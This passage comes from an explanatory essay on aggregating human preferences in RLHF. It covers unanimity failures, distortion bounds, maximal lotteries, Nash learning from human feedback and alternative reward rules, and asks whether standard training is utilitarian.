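Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on their weights. Unanimity holds for weighted sums of features if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in feature space and the distance between the two answers is the same in every pair. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent set of majority votes.

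These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Complete agreement is also rare among thousands of raters. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when a developer trains a model on a few written principles, each of which acts as a voter. A response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could then get the higher reward.

### How much welfare the method can lose

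In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far a method can fall short of the highest average utility. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility a model could give its users to the average utility they actually get. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a user prefers y to z with probability σ(β × the difference in utility). A higher β means more consistent choices. If users choose an answer with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6.

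When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.34 for β = 4.6. In other words, users may get only 43% of the average utility they could have had.

For example, suppose there are many possible answers, and about 19% of users value answer A at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. When users compare A with another answer, the first group nearly always chooses A, but the second group chooses the other answer only 61% of the time, because the difference matters little to them. A therefore wins exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other answer. The data give no reason to pick A, even though its average utility is about 0.19 and that of each other answer is about 0.08.

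RLHF has a worse guarantee. If the chatbot may move as far as it likes from its original behaviour, the distortion can exceed D but not D², which is about 5.5 here. The penalty for drifting makes matters worse, because it may keep the chatbot from giving the best answer and leave it to choose between answers whose scores are less reliable. Suppose users have these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
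| Most users (97%) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| The rest (3%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons are against C. B beats C 3.94% of the time, mostly because of its few keen supporters, and A beats C 3.90% of the time, so B gets a slightly higher reward than A. If the original model almost never produces C, and the penalty keeps it that way, training moves the chatbot towards B. Users then get less than a sixth of what A would have given them.

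In cases like this, the loss can grow exponentially with β. The loss has no upper limit if the developers don't choose the two answers in a pair independently. In this analysis, the same results hold for direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Other ways to combine the judgments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace Borda's rule with maximal lotteries. A lottery gives each answer with some probability. It is maximal if people are at least as likely to prefer its answer as the answer from any other lottery. In the first example, a majority prefers A to each of the other answers, so the maximal lottery always gives A. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, it gives each answer a third of the time. Adding an exact duplicate of an answer doesn't change the result, but Halpern and colleagues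 warn that a near-duplicate can.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a whole chatbot. Developers train the chatbot against rival versions of itself until no permitted version would beat it in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds D, even with the penalty for drifting, so no method has a better guarantee when each user supplies one comparison.

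Maximal lotteries rest on the moral assumption that a majority should prevail however little its members care, and the Pell Grant would do no better under this rule. Nash learning's guarantee limits the damage only because utilities stay between 0 and 1, and the limit loosens as β grows. Answering at random is a fair way to settle a dispute about colours, but a strange way to settle whether a medicine is safe.

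Other researchers start from the conditions they want a reward model to meet. Ge and colleagues designed a rule based on Copeland's that builds a ranking from the top down. At each step it picks the answer that beats the most rivals by majority, provided that some weighted sum of features could still produce the ranking. It never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers to it. The rule requires solving a long series of linear programs, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that developers can implement and that breaks the conditions less often than the usual method. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, provide training formulas that imitate several voting rules, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately.

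All these rules respect unanimity or majorities more reliably than Borda's rule, but they ignore the strength of people's preferences. Someone who thinks strength matters has little reason to prefer them to Borda's rule, which picks the better answer in one version of the first example and the worse one in the other.

Aouad and colleagues aim to maximize average utility, citing Harsanyi's theorem. Their sign estimator finds a reward function that agrees with as many recorded choices as possible, ignoring the size of the differences in reward. They prove that it ranks answers by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with artificial users, it disagreed with the population's true preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard RLHF. But the symmetry assumption excludes the most troublesome cases. In their example with a 70%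 majority and a badly harmed minority, the sign estimator would make the same mistake as RLHF, because the option the majority prefers still wins 51% of the comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when raters disagree or judge by different standards. They tested this on data in which some raters judged how helpful answers were and others judged how harmless they were. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. This scoring gives objections extra weight, which is closer to Rawls's concern for the worst case than to Bentham's sum.

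Asking each rater for slightly more information would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out the full distribution of preferences. Developers could then maximize whatever they thought right. Suppose one answer gives each of two people a utility of 2, and another gives one person 3 and the other 1. The sums are equal, but the product is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so a developer who maximized the product would choose the equal outcome.

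Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) go furthest in this direction in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They start from estimates of each person's preferences and maximize a weighted sum of utilities, with optional limits on how much any person or group may lose. They, too, cite Harsanyi to justify the sum. The weights and limits are moral choices that the developer has to make openly. A strict limit on losses will sometimes rule out the outcome with the highest weighted sum.

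### Whether the result is utilitarian

Standard RLHF resembles utilitarianism in that it counts every rater's comparisons equally, adds up the results and pushes the chatbot towards the highest-scoring answer. When users' choices are very noisy, it comes close to maximizing average utility. With β = 1, users would pick their worst answer over their best 27% of the time, and the distortion is at most 1.17 if there is no penalty for drifting from the original model. But people tend to choose more consistently when they care more, so the approximation is worst for the choices that matter most to them.

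The method also leaves out people a utilitarian would count, because it uses only the raters' preferences. If a chatbot helps someone write a fraudulent email, the victim's loss affects the reward only if the raters take it into account. Raters also don't usually report what is good for themselves. A rater may prefer an honest answer to a flattering one because she thinks honesty matters, or because the developer instructed her to. Adding up such judgments measures how much people approve of each answer, which matches total well-being only if they approve of answers in proportion to the good they do for everyone.

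So "utilitarian" is a misleading word for a chatbot trained in the standard way, even though its training maximizes a number. The word better fits the approach of Wojtowicz and colleagues, as long as the utilities measure well-being, everyone affected counts equally, and the developer sets no limits on losses.
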